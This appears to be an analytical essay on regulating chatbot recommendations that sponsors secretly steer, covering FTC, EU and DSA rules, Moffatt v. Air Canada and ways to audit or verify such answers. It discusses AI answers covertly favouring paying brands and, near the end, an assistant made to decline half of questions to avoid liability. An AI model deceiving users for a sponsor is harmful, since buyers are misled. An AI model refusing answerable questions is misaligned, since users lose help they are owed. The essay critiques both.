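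A dishonest chatbot answer is harder to detect than a fake review. Anyone can read a review, but usually only one buyer sees the chatbot's answer, and it looks the same whether or not someone paid for it. An investigator could find out whether someone paid by reading the system prompt and the sponsor's contract, but would first need a reason to investigate.

### Secret steering

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that directly addresses chatbot answers. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning that AI companies have led people to expect accurate and objective answers, so a company that secretly designs its system to pursue another aim may be deceiving them. Mistakes caused by the technology's limits generally do not count as deception.

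According to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company may be able to avoid deceiving people by telling the truth about its model's aims, but not in fine print. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's summary, *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, says that the disclosure must be more prominent the further the system departs from what users expect. It also says that the statement would create no new legal obligations and would only show how the FTC intends to apply existing law.

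The proposal is mostly about politics, with examples such as changing answers to promote an ideology or to avoid liability under state laws. But its reasoning also applies to a hidden instruction to recommend product A because its maker paid.

EFF (2026), a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the agency would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI answers are accurate enough, and that the statement was vague enough to help officials pressure AI companies. This objection seems stronger for political answers than for paid recommendations, because the FTC could show that a payment determined the answer without deciding which vacuum cleaner is better.

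### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, applied in time, and got no refund. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

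Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

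Rivers then considered whether this was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, and that relying on the statement was reasonable and had caused a loss. Rivers found that an airline owes this duty to its customers, and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada objected that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, but Rivers answered that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which came to 812.02 with interest and fees.

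The decision is a modest precedent. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls it an incremental development of the law on automated tools. In a message to a mailing list for lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases. Air Canada didn't explain how its chatbot worked or produce the contract terms it relied on, so a better-prepared company might persuade another tribunal that its terms protected it.

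A vacuum cleaner buyer who sued over "my pick is A" would have a weaker case than Moffatt. A shop probably owes its customers a duty of care, but it's less clear that the developer of a free chatbot owes one to everyone who asks it about vacuum cleaners. Air Canada's refund policy was also a fact the airline could have looked up, while "my pick is A" is closer to an opinion. A notice telling users to check important information might also make it less reasonable to rely on the answer.

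Even a buyer who won might receive very little. According to Rivers, damages are generally the difference between the price paid and the market value. If the buyer paid 300 dollars for a machine with a market value of 300 dollars, this rule gives them nothing, even if B would have suited the flat much better.

The sum Air Canada paid would not deter a company that misled customers deliberately. If we count the 650.88 dollars as its gain from each misled passenger and the 812.02 as its loss whenever one wins a claim, misleading people stays profitable until about four in five of them claim, and most people probably wouldn't. This calculation leaves out the bad publicity, which may have cost Air Canada much more. Moffatt found out about the mistake when the airline refused the refund, but a buyer who is fairly happy with A may never learn that B was better.

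### European law

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone can check whether a chatbot complies, but the rule does little for people who open ChatGPT, since they already know it's an AI, and it doesn't require the company to reveal who paid for an answer. It could matter more on a shop's website, where a buyer might mistake an assistant called Emma for an employee who owns the machine it recommends.

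The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices is more relevant to paid recommendations. It forbids traders to mislead consumers and lists practices that are always unfair. One is using editorial content to promote a product without making clear that the trader paid for it. Another, which the EU added in 2019, is showing search results without clearly disclosing payments for a higher ranking. A chatbot answer that names A because A's maker paid resembles both, though the EU did not write these rules with chatbots in mind. The rule on search results seems to allow paid rankings if the company discloses them, which differs from the FTC's headphone example.

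The Digital Services Act places additional duties on very large online search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as one on 31 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with these duties, which include assessing and reducing the risks ChatGPT poses to minors, health, elections and fundamental rights.

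Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI must also undergo independent audits, publish a repository of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. The designation is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million European search users, but ChatGPT can answer without searching the web, and it is unclear whether the additional duties cover those answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that they do, because OpenAI must also assess systems related to its search engine. If they don't, the duties could apply to "my pick is A" when ChatGPT looked up reviews first, but not when it answered from training alone.

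The Act mainly helps buyers by letting outsiders learn more about how the recommendations come about. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using its access under the Act to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. The Act doesn't make OpenAI liable for each poor recommendation, and the risks the Commission mentions don't include bad advice about vacuum cleaners.

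### Company promises and how to check them

OpenAI makes an unusually direct promise about advertising: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" (Pogorelec, 2026, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*). If someone can show that this is false, OpenAI could face legal consequences, because a false public statement about a product may count as deception under the FTC Act.

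| Promise | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| Ads do not influence answers | Compare answers with and without advertising, many times |
| Ads have labels and appear separately from answers | Look at the screen |
| The Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans have no ads | Look for a single ad |
| Advertisers cannot see people's chats | Hardly possible without access to OpenAI's systems |

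The most important promise for the buyer is one of the hardest to check. A researcher could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions on the free plan, which carries ads, and on a paid plan without ads, and see whether advertisers' products appear more often on the free plan. Because ChatGPT's recommendations vary so much, the researcher would need nearly 700 independent answers from each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in how often a brand appears. The plans may also use different models, so the researcher would also need to check whether rivals that don't advertise appear more often on the free plan too.

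This comparison would miss any influence that affected both plans equally, such as training the model to favour big advertisers. The repository of ads could help because it should show when each brand advertised in Europe. Researchers could then see whether ChatGPT began to recommend a brand on either plan after that brand's campaign started.

A promise to carry no ads is much easier to check, because one screenshot can disprove it. But it doesn't rule out other commercial deals, such as commissions when people buy through the company's chatbot.

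OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, is a weaker commitment than its promise about ads. The document lists honesty and transparency as one of five values. Outsiders can test whether a model follows it, for instance by giving the model a sponsor's instruction and checking whether it mentions the payment. If it doesn't, OpenAI can say that it is still working towards its goal, which it couldn't say if it broke the promise about ads.

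Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) is sceptical of such promises and notes that many users already believe they see paid placements in ChatGPT's answers. The essay argues that companies need to make verifiable commitments and that governments should require disclosure of paid endorsements. It also suggests that public agencies build their own AI models. A public agency would earn no commission on the products its model recommended, though it might be under pressure to favour domestic manufacturers.

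### Audits, disclosure and accuracy records

Independent auditors could read system prompts and advertising contracts that outsiders can't see, so they could find an instruction to favour A without collecting 700 answers. But audited companies usually pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a stake of their own. The FTC's Guides allow a similar arrangement for product certification. A paper company may display an environmental group's seal without disclosing that it paid the group a reasonable fee for the evaluation, because consumers expect certifiers to charge. This is sensible only if certifiers sometimes refuse a seal, so it would help if auditors published how often they find violations.

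Another proposal is to require companies to disclose their chatbots' instructions, known as system prompts. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing people the instructions roughly halved a persuasive chatbot's effect on their opinions. Real system prompts can be long, and companies may have legitimate reasons to keep parts of them secret. A narrower rule could require companies to disclose only the lines that favour particular products or companies. This would not reveal preferences that came from training, and a company could evade the rule by putting the sponsor's product into the search results given to the model.

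A published accuracy record would help the buyer more directly. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems meet agreed standards of competence in each subject before companies deploy them widely. Experts would supervise the tests, which would also measure whether a system keeps up with new information. Such a test could show whether a chatbot notices that A's maker has fitted a weaker motor.

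A record is useful only if it belongs to the model that gave the answer. Marchal and colleagues suggest that AI agents carry secure digital credentials, which could name the developer, the model's version and its main training data. The buyer's software could then check whether the tested version was the one that recommended A. All the researchers work at Google DeepMind or Google Research, and Google sells advertising around its AI answers. Their examples of what the credentials might contain don't include an agent's sponsors, but sponsors would be easy to add.

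Marchal and colleagues also want AI systems to provide a "justificatory audit trail". On request, an agent would explain how it reached its conclusion, which tools it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and what would change that conclusion. The vacuum cleaner buyer might learn that the chatbot chose A for its results on dog hair and would have chosen B for a flat with stairs. The researchers acknowledge that current models often produce a plausible explanation for an answer they had already reached. Such an explanation could make a paid recommendation more convincing, so it would need checking against what the system did.

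Marchal and colleagues propose that when one agent consults another, a log should record who asked, why, and which sources the reply drew on. The log might reveal, for example, that a price-comparison tool had added a product it was paid to include. But it would also show what people had been asking about, and the researchers recognise that someone could use such data for surveillance.

### Whether penalties make advice more accurate

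One objection to relying on liability is that it gives people someone to blame without making the advice any better. Suppose two shops use the same model with the same instructions to recommend vacuum cleaners, and only one has promised to compensate customers for bad recommendations. The recommendation is equally likely to be right in either shop, so the promise isn't evidence about which vacuum cleaner is better, although it matters if something goes wrong.

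The usual reply is that a shop that has to pay for its assistant's mistakes will fix the assistant. Marchal and colleagues similarly argue that human experts' credibility rests partly on peer review and penalties for dishonesty. About a year before the tribunal ruled against it in the Moffatt case, Air Canada said it had noted the problem so that it could update its chatbot. It might have done so without any threat of liability, since a chatbot that contradicts company policy also causes problems for the company.

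Penalties change what companies do, but they may not make the advice more accurate. In a proposed statement, the FTC warns that Colorado's AI law, under which companies may be liable for discriminatory outcomes, could distort answers by leading companies to steer their systems away from what users expect.

Whether liability makes recommendations better evidence depends on how the company responds. The source in the earlier example, with a likelihood ratio of 4, recommends A in 80 of 100 cases where A suits the buyer and in 20 of 100 where it doesn't. If liability leads the company to test its recommendations and halve the bad ones, the ratio rises to 8, and a buyer who first thought A was 30% likely to be suitable should now put it at about 77%. But the company might instead have its assistant decline to answer half of all questions. It would then recommend A in 40 good cases and 10 bad ones,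 and the ratio would still be 4. The company would face half as many complaints, but the remaining recommendations would be no more reliable than before.

The law is therefore more likely to improve advice if it penalises something that companies can best avoid by advising better. A penalty for hidden payments does this when a sponsor has influenced the recommendation, but not when the model is wrong about vacuum cleaners. A money-back guarantee covers both cases. The buyer only has to decide within thirty days that the vacuum cleaner is too noisy, without proving carelessness or finding a sponsor. The guarantee works less well for faults that take years to appear, and for buyers who are content with their vacuum cleaner because they have never tried a better one.

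Developers can also penalise a model directly during training. Marchal and colleagues suggest lowering an agent's reward if it achieved its goal by misleading a person or another agent. This could make the model less likely to mislead buyers, as long as the developer can tell which answers were misleading.
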